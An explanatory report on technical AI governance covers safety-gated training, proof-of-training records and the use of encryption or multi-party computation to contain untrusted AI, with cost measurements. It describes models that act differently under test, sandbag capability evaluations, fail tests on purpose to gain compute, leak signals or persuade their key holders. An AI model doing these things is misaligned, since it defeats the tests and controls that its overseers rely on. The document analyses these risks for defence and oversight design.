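If signatories approve a run only once, at the start, they commit to a model that nobody has yet been able to test. Safety-gated training would divide the run into stages and require the model to pass an evaluation before each new stage. Petrie and colleagues describe a version of this method, without using that name, in which the chips would block further training if the developer skipped a scheduled test or the model exceeded a limit on some dangerous capability. Belfield also expects independent evaluations throughout training, and OpenAI has proposed that developers make a safety case before training continues.

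None of the twenty mechanisms that Ansari surveyed is a working system of this kind, and the guarantee processor that would enforce the stages does not exist. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype of one component, which uses existing confidential-computing hardware to test a model without showing the model to the testers or the test to the developer.

The 10²⁶ FLOP run from the licensing example, which takes 29 days at full speed, could be divided into stages. Capability tends to rise with each doubling of compute, so it makes sense to place the gates at doublings. Gates after 1.25, 2.5 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall on about days 4, 7 and 14 of training, leaving half the run for the final stage. At each gate, the developer would save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, for the testers to examine. If each evaluation took three days and the chips sat idle meanwhile, the run would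 take 38 days instead of 29.

If the signatories must approve each stage, every gate adds another chance of deadlock. This run needs four approvals, including the one to start. With the absence rate used above, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 3 per cent under a 3-of-5 rule and 88 per cent under a 5-of-5 rule. Having the hardware apply the test score automatically would avoid this problem, but nobody could then use judgement when the score was misleading.

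### What the gate inherits from its test

Testers can only look for capabilities they have thought of, and Petrie and colleagues expect it to be hard to list all the dangerous ones in advance. Repeating a test helps only if it misses things by chance. If a test has a random one-in-five chance of missing a capability, three tests will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, but if none of the questions covers that capability, all three will miss it. Early checkpoints are also harder to test because they have not yet had the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use its knowledge. Testers might have to do some of that training themselves to find out what a checkpoint could become.

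Some models behave differently when tested. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and badly later. A developer could do the same, or train a model to do poorly on tests of dangerous skills. A gate gives the developer a strong motive to do so because an expensive run depends on the result. Keeping the test questions secret prevents the developer from training on them, but does not help if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Detailed training records might reveal the deception, but they are hard to check without exposing the company's secrets.

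A capability can also appear between checkpoints. In the example, the model might pass its test on day 14 and acquire a dangerous skill on day 16, almost two weeks before the next test at the end of the run. More frequent gates would shorten that period but add idle time. Testers could also set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. That margin works if the skill improves gradually, but a sudden jump could carry the model past both levels within one stage, and the gate would then stop training only after the model was already dangerous.

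### Checking that the approved run took place

If the hardware cannot enforce the declaration, a developer could get approval for one run and carry out another. Inspectors cannot check which run took place by repeating the training, because that would double the cost and, as Aguirre and Millet note, the same code and data can produce different parameters each time.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record that inspectors could spot-check. Training consists of a long series of small updates:

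new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error on a batch of examples changes with each parameter, and the learning rate sets the size of each update. The developer logs which examples are in each batch and periodically saves the parameters. An inspector picks random intervals between saved copies, repeats the updates and checks that they lead to the next copy, allowing for small differences between machines. This record must start from random parameters, or from a model with a valid record of its own, so that the developer cannot hide earlier training.

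Spot checks take little compute but can miss small changes. Suppose the inspector repeats 60 of the 1,000 intervals in the record, using 6 per cent of the original compute. The chance of missing every falsified interval is less than 5 per cent if the developer falsified 50, but 94 per cent if the developer falsified only one.

A more basic weakness is that the method's records can be forged. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little computation, and that a full repair depends on a better understanding of how training works. Jia and colleagues had argued that one kind of forgery, working backwards from a finished model, would take at least as much computation as training the model. The laboratory that developed the method also took part in a reassessment, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You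 Think* (2022).

Jia and colleagues wanted to help developers prove ownership of a model and to check work done by untrusted computers, so the developer had to show that it had done enough computation. A regulator also needs to know that the developer did not secretly train something else. Petrie and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", in which the receipts for every job, together with any idle time, must add up to the full capacity of the data centre.

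Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to regulation in 2023. As Ansari describes the proposal, firmware on each chip would periodically save a copy of the parameters and hash it, then store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The inspectors would check the logs from a sample of chips against the developer's account of the training, or "training transcript". Hashes made during the run would make it harder to invent a false history afterwards. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for runs of this size, and suggested that both sides agree on a neutral computing cluster for the checks. He left the design of a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work.

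Proof of training was still at the research stage in 2026. Ansari judged it technically plausible but said it lacked a working prototype that regulators could use. The closest is AICert, a small demonstration that Aguirre and Millet built around the security chips on ordinary server motherboards. The chip attests to the software on the server and links the hashes of the training code and data to those of the finished parameters in a signed certificate. AICert can record a training run but cannot block one, and it covers only fine-tuning, a short round of further training on an existing model. No outsider had audited it when Aguirre and Millet published it in 2024.

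Researchers are still working out how to provide evidence about AI systems from training to deployment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed what technical foundations could provide it. In the meantime, Petrie and colleagues suggest a simpler option for claims that a machine cannot check. An inspector could read the detailed training records in a closed room while the developer's staff watched, and leave with only what he or she remembered.

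## Encrypting a model so that only key holders can use it

Anyone who gets a copy of a trained model's parameters can run it on suitable chips, whatever approvals the training run needed. Encrypting the parameters would make a stolen copy useless without the key. With ordinary encryption, however, the developer has to decrypt the parameters before every use, which leaves them readable in the computer's memory. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only someone with the private key can read the result. *Private AI* (Lauter, 2017) compares this to giving a jeweller gold in a locked glove box. The jeweller can work on the gold through the gloves but cannot take it out, and the owner unlocks the box when the work is finished.

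### Adding numbers without reading them

A toy scheme shows the principle. It works modulo 1,000, which means that it keeps only the last three digits of any result. The secret key is the number 7, and each message is a single digit. To encrypt a message *m*, the owner picks a random number *a* and writes down the pair

(*a*, 7*a* + 100*m* + a small error).

If *a* is 13 and the error is 3, the message 2 becomes (13, 294), because 91 + 200 + 3 = 294. If *a* is 20 and the error is −2, the message 3 becomes (20, 438). A computer that does not know the secret can still add the two pairs, which gives (33, 732). The owner decrypts the sum by subtracting 7 × 33 = 231 from 732. That leaves 501, which rounds to 500, so the answer is 5.

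Anyone can also encrypt a message without knowing the secret if the owner publishes some encryptions of zero. For example, (50, 352) encrypts zero with an error of 2. Adding 400 to its second number gives (50, 752), a valid encryption of 4. A collection of encryptions of zero can therefore serve as a public key.

The toy scheme is completely insecure because it has only 1,000 possible secrets. A wrong guess usually leaves a remainder that is nowhere near a multiple of 100, so an attacker with a handful of encrypted messages could find the 7 by trial and error. Practical schemes use far larger secrets. Université Grenoble Alpes' *NTC Final exam* (2015) asked students to analyse a scheme of nearly the same form, with a long list of secret numbers in place of the 7 and a large prime in place of 1,000. If that scheme added no errors, an attacker who knew enough of the messages could find the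 list with school algebra. The errors turn the attacker's task into a problem called Learning With Errors, which nobody has found an efficient way to solve, though nobody has proved that it is hard.

The errors also limit how much a computer can calculate. If it adds twenty toy messages that each have an error of 3, the total error is 60, and the answer rounds to the wrong digit. Multiplying encrypted numbers makes the errors grow much faster. In 2009 Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme, which lets a computer keep calculating for as long as necessary. From time to time the computer runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same number with a smaller error.

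Addition and multiplication on single bits can reproduce a computer's logic gates, so they are enough to run any program. The program can be secret too, because an interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions, takes the program as data. A computer can therefore run a public interpreter on an encrypted program. It has to work through every possible branch and memory location, because the encryption hides which ones the program uses.

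### Christiano's box for an untrusted AI

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagined that somebody had designed a very capable AI that might be dangerous to run. People would like to ask it for the design of a safe AI, but they don't want to give it any influence over the world, even through the heat and radio waves that its computer gives off. He assumed that researchers already had an automatic test that could certify some AI programs as safe. His procedure has five steps:

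1. The operators encrypt the untrusted AI and all the information it will need. They keep the private key well away from the computer that will run it.
2. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. The AI's answer, which should be the program of a safe AI, is also in encrypted form.
3. The operators delete the untrusted AI.
4. The computer runs the safety test on the encrypted answer. The test produces a single encrypted bit, for pass or fail, and the operators decrypt only that bit.
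5. If the answer fails, they decrypt nothing else. If it passes, the computer runs the new AI, still encrypted, and the operators decrypt only what the new AI produces.

The argument that the box is safe is a proof by contradiction. If the encrypted AI could make its computer give off an unusual pattern of heat, anyone who measured the heat could tell the AI apart from a harmless program encrypted the same way, and would have broken the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI cannot affect its surroundings in any way that an observer could detect.

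Christiano's box can also hold an AI working on a more ordinary problem. The box is safest when the problem has only one correct answer and a program can check it, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. If there are several correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give.

Years later, Christiano commented that he thought the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the scheme or found it interesting.

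### Trask's encrypted neural network

Christiano did not build a working system, but seven years later Andrew Trask, writing online as iamtrask (2017), published working code for a small neural network that stayed encrypted throughout its training. Other researchers had already run neural networks on encrypted data to protect people's privacy, whereas Trask encrypted the network's parameters and trained it on unencrypted data.

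He had to adapt the network to the encryption. His scheme handled only whole numbers, so he multiplied every value by a factor such as 1,000 and corrected for this at the end. The network also used a curve called a sigmoid, which addition and multiplication cannot produce exactly. He replaced it with the first few terms of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that follows the curve closely over a limited range.

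One of Trask's networks learned a simple logical rule, and another learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. He chose an encryption scheme that was easy to explain and warned that it might be less secure than the alternatives. The networks were tiny, so the code demonstrates the method but shows little about how it would work for a large language model.

The network's predictions are encrypted, and so is the training loss, which measures how wrong they are. The key holder can decrypt individual predictions or the whole network. Trask wanted to allow "unlimited learning" while keeping a human in control of how it was applied.

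### A kill switch made of key shares

In Trask's scheme, a single person can release the AI. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes dividing the key among several custodians instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The custodians would monitor the system's inputs and outputs, and a quorum of them would have to contribute their shares of the key before anyone could submit a readable question or receive a readable answer. If they saw signs of dangerous behaviour, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible, though this would work only if nobody had kept copies. The computer could keep calculating, but nobody could give it new information or read its results.

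As with a divided approval key, whoever controls the computer that reassembles the shares might copy the complete key. To prevent this, the proposal relies on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can extract the secrets inside it. Homomorphic encryption also hides a program but leaves the results encrypted. Because an obfuscated program can produce readable results, it could contain the key, check that a quorum had approved a request, and decrypt only the approved answer.

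Perfect obfuscation is impossible for some programs. The kill switch would use a weaker kind called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Christiano later wrote that credible designs for it existed and that it would suit his box better than homomorphic encryption, but would be even less competitive.

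Threshold encryption works like a threshold signature, with each custodian doing part of the decryption. *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, by Cho, Kim and Lee, presents two efficient attacks on a 2018 design that split the key using the polynomial method described earlier for approval keys. The attacks break the design's guarantee that partial decryptions reveal nothing beyond the final answer.

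A commenter on the kill switch proposal objected that a power switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job. The proposer replied that encryption also makes stolen copies of the model useless without a quorum of key holders, which a power switch can't do, and recommended using both.

### Terrisse's three computers

All these schemes would fail if somebody found an efficient way to break the encryption. Terrisse wanted a box that would stay secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) relied on an encryption scheme for quantum computers, but Terrisse later found that an observer could extract information about the program inside the box.

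*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) instead uses secure multi-party computation, which two groups of cryptographers invented independently in the 1980s. The owner splits the program into shares and gives them to three parties, who run it together without any of them learning what it is. The shares are points on a graph, as they are when an approval key is divided, but here each secret is the height of a straight line at *x* = 0. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

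Suppose the secrets are 2 and 4, and the owner hides them in the lines *y* = 2 + 3*x* and *y* = 4 + *x*. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the first line has heights 5, 8 and 11, and the second has heights 5, 6 and 7. Each party receives one height from each line. If they add their two numbers, they get 10, 14 and 18, which lie on a line that starts from 6, the sum of the secrets. If they multiply them, they get 25, 48 and 77, which lie on a parabola that starts from 8, the product. (Real systems again keep only remainders.)

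It takes three points to determine a parabola, so all three parties have to take part in every multiplication. After each one, they turn the parabola back into a line, because a second multiplication would otherwise produce a more complicated curve that three points could not determine. To do this, they add to the product a random number that none of them knows, reveal only the sum, and use it to place the product on a new line.

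No mathematical breakthrough can defeat this method, because a single share contains no information about the secret. But any two parties who pool their shares can read everything. Terrisse therefore relies on the parties not to collude, to follow the protocol correctly, and to have private connections between them, rather than on a mathematical assumption. Adding parties makes the system safer, because more of them would have to collude.

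Terrisse tested the method on simple grid programs such as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. The protected version ran about three times slower than the ordinary one. The test kept all three sets of shares on one computer, so it did not include the delay of sending messages between distant sites. In a real system the computers would have to be far apart, in case one picked up stray signals from another. Researchers have confirmed such leaks at up to 87.5 metres. Terrisse recommends a separation of at least a kilometre, but says even this might not be enough.

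### What the keys control

The schemes differ in how much can happen without the key holders or, in Terrisse's case, the three parties:

| Scheme | What can continue without them | What needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The entire run, including any improvements the AI makes to itself | Reading the test result and the approved AI's output |
| Trask | Training on any amount of readable data | Reading the predictions and training loss, or unlocking the network |
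| Kill switch | Calculation with data that is already inside | Adding new data and reading any output |
| Terrisse | Nothing beyond simple addition | Every multiplication |

Homomorphic encryption therefore controls whether people can read and use an AI's outputs, but it does not directly control how capable the AI becomes. Each training step improves the encrypted parameters just as it would improve readable ones, and no key holder has to approve it. Christiano expected that the AI in his box might have to make itself smarter before it could solve the problem. Encrypted training is also very slow, but the delay comes from the amount of computation required and would be the same if the key holders approved everything.

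The keys could still slow progress indirectly. AI systems speed up AI research partly by writing code and suggesting experiments, and an encrypted model's output is useless until a key holder decrypts it. Key holders could also delay training that depends on the outside world. Reinforcement learning can continue in encrypted form if a program grades the model's attempts, but not if people have to read them or the model has to use a website. Engineers would also have trouble noticing that a run had gone wrong if they couldn't decrypt the training loss. None of this would stop an AI that could improve itself without anything being decrypted.

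Encrypted containment gives developers and governments more time to test a new model and respond before anyone uses it. It could also make the change more sudden. If a model improved for a year in encrypted form and somebody then released the key, the whole year's progress would become available at once.

Terrisse's method gives the three parties more direct control, since training consists largely of multiplications and any party can stop it by disconnecting. That makes it more like multiparty approval of training runs, although Terrisse designed it to contain a dangerous program.

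None of the schemes can stop a developer from training an unencrypted model with the same code and data. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) points out that companies build advanced AI in order to deploy it, so the firms best able to contain their models also have the strongest financial reasons not to. Encryption could restrain an unwilling developer only if another mechanism, such as a licensed chip, blocked unencrypted training.

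### The missing safety test

Christiano's box depends on a test that can recognise a safe AI, and no such test exists. *FHE Can't Save Us* describes a pipeline with the same weakness. The developer would train and evaluate a model in encrypted form, then decrypt it if it passed and delete it if it failed. Encryption would not correct errors in the evaluation, so the developer could still decrypt an unsafe model or delete a safe one.

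One critic of Christiano's proposal argued that anyone who understood safety well enough to write the test could probably build a safe AI directly. The critic also thought it much harder to judge a finished program from a hostile superintelligence than to keep an AI safe while trusted people developed it step by step. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, so the untrusted AI could prove that its design was safe and a simple program could check the proof.

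That reply works for mathematics, where people can state exactly what they want proved. Nobody has a comparable definition of a safe AI, and proving that a program meets the wrong definition wouldn't show that it is safe. The test could reject many safe designs without doing harm, but it must never accept a dangerous one, even if a superintelligence had searched for a design that would fool it. Christiano identified the test, not the encryption, as the weak point.

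He suggested starting with simpler tests. For example, the AI might look for a short program that predicted some physical measurements, and the test would check the program's length and predictions. This seems much more realistic. It would let people get some kinds of answers from an untrusted AI, but it wouldn't show whether the AI was safe to release.

Even a pass or fail result gives the AI some influence. Another commenter suggested that it could deliberately fail, hoping its operators would try again with a similar AI and more computing power. The operators could prevent this by deciding in advance how many attempts to make, but they might find it hard to stop after spending a great deal on a run that produced nothing.

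### Leaks from the computer

A program can signal to an outsider in ways the hardware's designers did not intend, by changing how long it takes or how much power its computer uses. One commenter suggested that a boxed AI might alternate long and short calculations to send Morse code. Christiano answered that an encrypted program cannot pause or choose a shorter calculation. The computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the program is doing, and it handles only encrypted numbers. An observer can learn little more than the program's length and how long the operators let it run.

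This answer works well for the computer that runs the AI, but it may not apply to the computers that encrypt and decrypt, because they handle the key. Christiano acknowledged that stray radiation from those computers might reveal the key to a sufficiently capable AI. He suggested that a quantum computer could encrypt and decrypt without leaking the key.

Decrypting results can reveal the key even if no one leaks it. In the toy scheme, an operator could ask the key holder to decrypt the pair (100, 0). The key holder would subtract 700 from 0, get 300 modulo 1,000, and report 3, which reveals that the last digit of the secret is 7. Practical homomorphic schemes are also generally vulnerable to requests chosen to expose the key. Key holders should therefore decrypt only results they know came from the approved calculation.

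A very capable AI might break the encryption mathematically. This would be difficult from inside the box, even if the AI knew how, because the encryption uses random numbers that it cannot see. It therefore does not know what its own encrypted data looks like. An outsider with a copy of that data, perhaps helped by another AI, would find this easier. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in July 2026, was fairly optimistic about AI systems that become good at breaking codes. He expected that, in the best case, their attacks would increase confidence in the hard problems they could not solve, unless they solved every one that cryptographers rely on.

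Bugs are a more familiar danger, and several of Christiano's critics noted that programmers often introduce them when they turn a secure mathematical scheme into code. He replied that most of these bugs are in the complicated systems around the encryption, and that his box would need very little around it. The kill switch is far more complicated because it needs an obfuscated program, custodians and a constant exchange of questions and answers.

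### Persuading the key holders

A boxed AI cannot persuade anyone if nobody reads its output, but a curious key holder might decrypt an answer that had failed the test. Christiano proposed destroying the original key and keeping one that could decrypt only approved answers. In 2010 he was confident that cryptographers could design such a key, but he had no design himself. Obfuscation could in principle provide such a key.

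The kill switch is more vulnerable to persuasion because its custodians have to read the AI's outputs to judge them. A commenter called the custodians the weakest link, and the proposal's author agreed. The AI might convince them that it was harmless, or be so useful that they would not want to turn it off. The author hoped that keeping the custodians anonymous would make them harder to threaten, and claimed only that the kill switch was marginally better than a physical switch.

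Reading more of an AI's output makes the AI more useful to people but also gives it more chances to mislead them. In the discussion of Christiano's box, somebody suggested asking the AI for a textbook on how to build a safe AI, for researchers to study. Christiano considered this far too risky. He thought that even if the first readers only wrote a new textbook for a second group, the AI might have influenced them to pass on its errors. He preferred answers short and simple enough for a program to check before any person saw them.

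### Working on a model nobody can see

Developers normally inspect a model throughout its training. They follow the training loss, read sample answers and sometimes study the numbers inside the network to learn how it reaches its conclusions. Encryption hides all of this, including signs that the model has learned to deceive its testers. Encrypting an untrusted model would therefore make it harder to find out whether it is safe to trust.

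The developers could also run their tests in encrypted form and decrypt only the results, as the pipeline in *FHE Can't Save Us* would do. This works for tests they can specify in advance, such as a fixed set of questions with known answers. It is less suited to research on a model's internals, where researchers often don't know what to look for until they see something strange. The developers could decrypt more results to follow up, but each decryption would release more information from a model they had encrypted because they did not trust it.

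## What encrypted computation costs

Running a language model under fully homomorphic encryption takes thousands of times as long as running it normally. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the same chips with and without encryption. One Nvidia B200 took 0.02 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 241 seconds when the prompt was encrypted, about 12,000 times as long.

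### Where the cost comes from

Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate decimal numbers and packs many of them into one ciphertext, or piece of encrypted data. In the settings Jayashankar and colleagues chose, a ciphertext is two lists of 65,536 whole numbers, each up to 1,446 bits long. It holds 32,768 values and takes up as much as 24 megabytes, about 360 times the 66 kilobytes those values would normally need.

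The model's parameters also grow, even if they stay unencrypted, because the computer has to convert them to a format similar to that of the ciphertexts before it can multiply the two. For Llama-3-8B, the conversion turned about 16 gigabytes into 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed the converted numbers to just under one terabyte by using repeated patterns in them, but that is still far more than a single chip can hold.

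As in the toy scheme described earlier, each ciphertext contains a small error that grows when the computer multiplies. CKKS limits the error by rescaling the ciphertext after each multiplication, but this also shortens the long numbers inside it. When they become too short, the computer cannot multiply again. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-generation system that allows at most thirteen multiplications in a row.

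Bootstrapping, the refresh step that Gentry introduced, lengthens the numbers so the calculation can continue. It is itself an encrypted calculation, and in *Cachemir* it uses up fifteen successive multiplications to make thirteen more available. Jayashankar and colleagues cut the time for one bootstrap to 14.5 milliseconds on a B200, but the 128-token prompt needs 5,890 bootstraps, which at that speed would take about 85 of the 241 seconds. In *Cachemir*, bootstrapping takes 59 per cent of the running time on a graphics chip and 75 per cent on an ordinary processor.

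Language models also use functions that CKKS cannot compute directly. One of them, softmax, turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. CKKS can only add, multiply and move values within a ciphertext, so engineers approximate the exponential and the division with polynomials, as Trask did for his small network. The scores inside a large model vary much more, so the polynomials have to be accurate over a wider range.

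Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, explain that a wider range generally requires a longer polynomial. A few extreme values can therefore slow the calculation for all the others. The team chose its ranges by running the model on sample texts, so later inputs may fall outside them, where a polynomial can give wildly wrong answers.

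Division is especially slow. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, found that computing 1/*x* by repeated approximation took more than 40 seconds. They cut this to about five seconds by doing that step in a second encryption scheme that looks up the answer in a table without decrypting the input.

### Measured times for language models

You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, built software that decides automatically how to divide encrypted work among chips. Their result for Llama-3-8B is the fastest of those below, all of which come from a single chip:

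| Model and task | Chip | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (0.3 million parameters), classifying an image | B200 | 0.46 s | 0.002 s | 230 | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| BERT-Base (110 million), processing 128 tokens | B200 | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | 5,700 | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, processing 128 tokens | B200 | 241 s | 0.02 s | 12,000 | Jayashankar and colleagues |
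| Llama-3-8B, processing 128 tokens | H100 | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | 3,000 | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, generating one token after 512 | A100 | 311 s | about 0.008 s | 40,000 | Yu, Ding and colleagues |

The last two overheads are estimates. The unencrypted H100 time comes from Jayashankar and colleagues, who used the same model and prompt length. The A100 time is based on the assumption that the chip must read all 16 gigabytes of parameters from memory, at about 2 terabytes a second, to generate a token.

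Generating text has a higher overhead than reading a prompt because the model produces one token at a time, which leaves much of each ciphertext unused. At 311 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take 43 hours. The time per token is uncertain. Yu, Soto and colleagues reported 97 seconds for *Cachemir* on an A100, but when Yu, Ding and colleagues rebuilt that system for comparison, they got 490 seconds. Both teams estimated the time per token by adding up the times of separate components.

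Using more chips shortens the wait but increases total chip time. In a test by You et al., eight H100s processed the prompt in 25.3 seconds, only 3.7 times faster than one. The speedup was limited because many of the bootstraps have to happen one after another and the chips spend time exchanging data.

These systems were designed to protect a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, so the parameters stay readable. The containment schemes encrypt the parameters instead. Once encrypted parameters are applied to readable data, the results are encrypted too, so the computer has to multiply one ciphertext by another in later steps. This requires an extra operation called key switching, which multiplication by a readable number avoids. Encryption would also hide the repeated patterns that made the parameters compressible. An encrypted model would therefore probably need more computation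 than these measurements suggest.

### Encrypted training

Each training step does all the work of inference and also updates the parameters, and a run takes thousands or millions of steps. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) calls encrypted training of deep networks "largely underexplored" and cites its much greater demands on computation and memory.

Published demonstrations are small. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on a graphics chip, or about three seconds per update. The network identified 90.35 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 90.41 per cent for an unencrypted copy. Without encryption, an ordinary laptop can train a network this small in seconds.

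Fine-tuning a language model is harder. *Felid* (2026) describes a method that takes 651 seconds to process 16 examples and update a transformer, the type of network used in language models. An earlier method took 5,238 seconds under the same settings. Bootstrapping accounts for 60 per cent of the 651 seconds. At this speed, one pass over 10,000 examples would take nearly five days.

*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of the difficulty when fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The server multiplies the encrypted data by the model's unencrypted parameters. The customer's computer decrypts each result, computes functions such as softmax, and encrypts the data again for the next step. The customer also keeps the small set of new parameters that training changes.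 This arrangement protects the customer's data, but it could not contain an untrusted model, because someone with the key must decrypt intermediate results throughout. The researchers considered that fully encrypted training currently requires too much computation to be practical for large language models.

No one has measured how much encrypted computation would slow the training of a frontier model. If it made training 10,000 times slower, the 29-day training run used in earlier examples would take about 800 years on the same chips.

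### What specialised chips might add

Most of the systems above run on graphics chips designed for other work. Researchers have also designed processors specifically for homomorphic encryption, but the speeds they quote should be read with caution. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their software with three such designs, CraterLake, ARK and Cinnamon, and noted that all the figures for those designs came from simulations rather than measurements on finished chips.

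The simulated advantage is also fairly modest. Eight B200s running the team's software roughly matched CraterLake, while ARK was 2.3 times faster and an eight-chip version of Cinnamon was 4.4 times faster. If Cinnamon's advantage carried over to Llama-3-8B, it would cut the prompt time on eight chips from 43 seconds to about ten, still hundreds of times longer than one B200 takes without encryption. None of the three designs could run the model as they stand, because it does not fit in their memory and they cannot fetch data from outside as they work. Jayashankar and colleagues also consider the designs too expensive to manufacture for widespread use at present.

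### Does the cost double with every step?

*FHE Can't Save Us* describes the pipeline of encrypted training and testing but argues that the overhead makes it impractical. It puts the overhead at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and says that even several breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware might reduce it only to a factor of 10 to 100. Better chips would take years to reach mass production, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It also argues that companies would not voluntarily pay even ten times as much for training.

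To support this, the post estimates that the cost grows as λ⁴ × 2^*L*, where λ measures the strength of the encryption and *L* is the circuit depth, the number of operations that must run in sequence. If this were right, each additional sequential step would double the cost, and hardware improvements could not keep up.

The formula is wrong for modern schemes. In the version of Llama-3-8B that Fan and colleagues built, the depths of the polynomials alone add up to 1,290 across the model's 32 layers. Doubling the computation for each level of depth would multiply it by about 10³⁸⁸, yet the team ran the model on a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100.

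According to You and colleagues, the number of multiplications a CKKS ciphertext can support grows roughly in proportion to its length. A calculation twice as deep therefore needs a ciphertext about twice as long, even without bootstrapping. Rescaling prevents the length from growing exponentially by controlling errors. Without it, each multiplication would roughly square the error, doubling its number of digits, and the ciphertext would have to double in length to leave room for it.

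With bootstrapping, the computer refreshes the ciphertexts every dozen or so multiplications, so they do not need to grow, and the total computation increases roughly with the number of operations. Depth still matters, because a deeper calculation needs more refreshes and leaves less work that chips can do in parallel. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes depth as the main source of overhead in encrypted training. But doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of refreshes, rather than doubling the computation with every step.

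The post's practical conclusion still holds for frontier training, because the measured overheads for language models fall within its range and a factor of 10,000 is prohibitive whether or not the formula is right. But one of its examples overstates the overhead. The post puts the time to multiply two encrypted 32-bit integers at about nine seconds. Multiplying them unencrypted takes nanoseconds, so the overhead would be in the billions. CKKS can process as many as 32,768 values in each operation, which reduces the time per value.

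The correction matters more for the future, because a large constant factor can shrink, and this one has been shrinking quickly. In 2025, a system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100. A year later, You et al. ran it in 24.6 seconds on the same type of chip, mainly through better software. The post's claim that the overhead is a fundamental property of the encryption is therefore too strong, although nobody has shown how to reduce it to a factor of 10 or 100 for a large model.

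### Splitting the work or trusting the chip

*FHE Can't Save Us* also estimates that adding secure multi-party computation to homomorphic encryption, so that several parties share control, would multiply the overhead by another 100 or more. Multi-party computation can also replace homomorphic encryption, as it does in Terrisse's three-computer box. Each party then works with shares about as small as the original numbers, so the arithmetic takes little computation, but the parties have to exchange messages whenever they multiply.

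Exchanging those messages can be very slow. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists two systems from 2023 that ran LLaMA-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters. PUMA took 200 seconds per token and BumbleBee took 832. These times are similar to those for homomorphic encryption on an A100, although the hardware and models differ. For the smaller BERT-Base, Jayashankar and colleagues cite 91 seconds over a local network for BOLT, which combines the two methods. Their own system took 28.3 seconds on one B200.

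Messages take longer to travel between distant computers. If three governments kept their computers on different continents and each exchange took a tenth of a second, 1,000 successive exchanges would add 100 seconds, however fast the computers were. Putting the computers in one building would remove most of the delay but make it easier for someone to tamper with all of them.

Trusted hardware is much cheaper than either method. Nvidia's confidential computing, for example, decrypts data inside a protected area, so the chip does ordinary arithmetic on ordinary numbers. Most of the extra work is in encrypting data as it enters and leaves. The lower price comes with more to trust:

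| Method | Main cost | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Thousands of times more computation | The mathematical problem behind the encryption, and whoever holds the key |
| Multi-party computation | Messages between the parties for every multiplication | That too few parties will collude to reconstruct the secret |
| Trusted hardware | Encrypting data on its way in and out | The chipmaker, its firmware and keys, and the chip's resistance to tampering |

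Homomorphic encryption requires the least trust if the only aim is secrecy, but it does not show that the computer performed the right calculation. A dishonest operator could run a different program and return its encrypted result, so a containment scheme would need a separate way to check which model had run.

### Using the overhead as a throttle

A cost this large would slow AI development if every developer had to pay it. Suppose the compute available for the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. A developer whose training costs *k* times as much must wait until its compute has grown by a factor of *k*, which takes

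years of delay = ln *k* / ln 5.

An overhead of 100 means a delay of 2.9 years, 1,000 means 4.3 years, 10,000 means 5.7 years and 1,000,000 means 8.6 years. The delay rises slowly with overhead because compute grows fivefold each year. If compute instead doubled every six months, as Heim and colleagues found, it would grow only fourfold a year, and an overhead of 1,000 would mean a delay of five years. Better training methods would shorten all these delays if they also worked under encryption.

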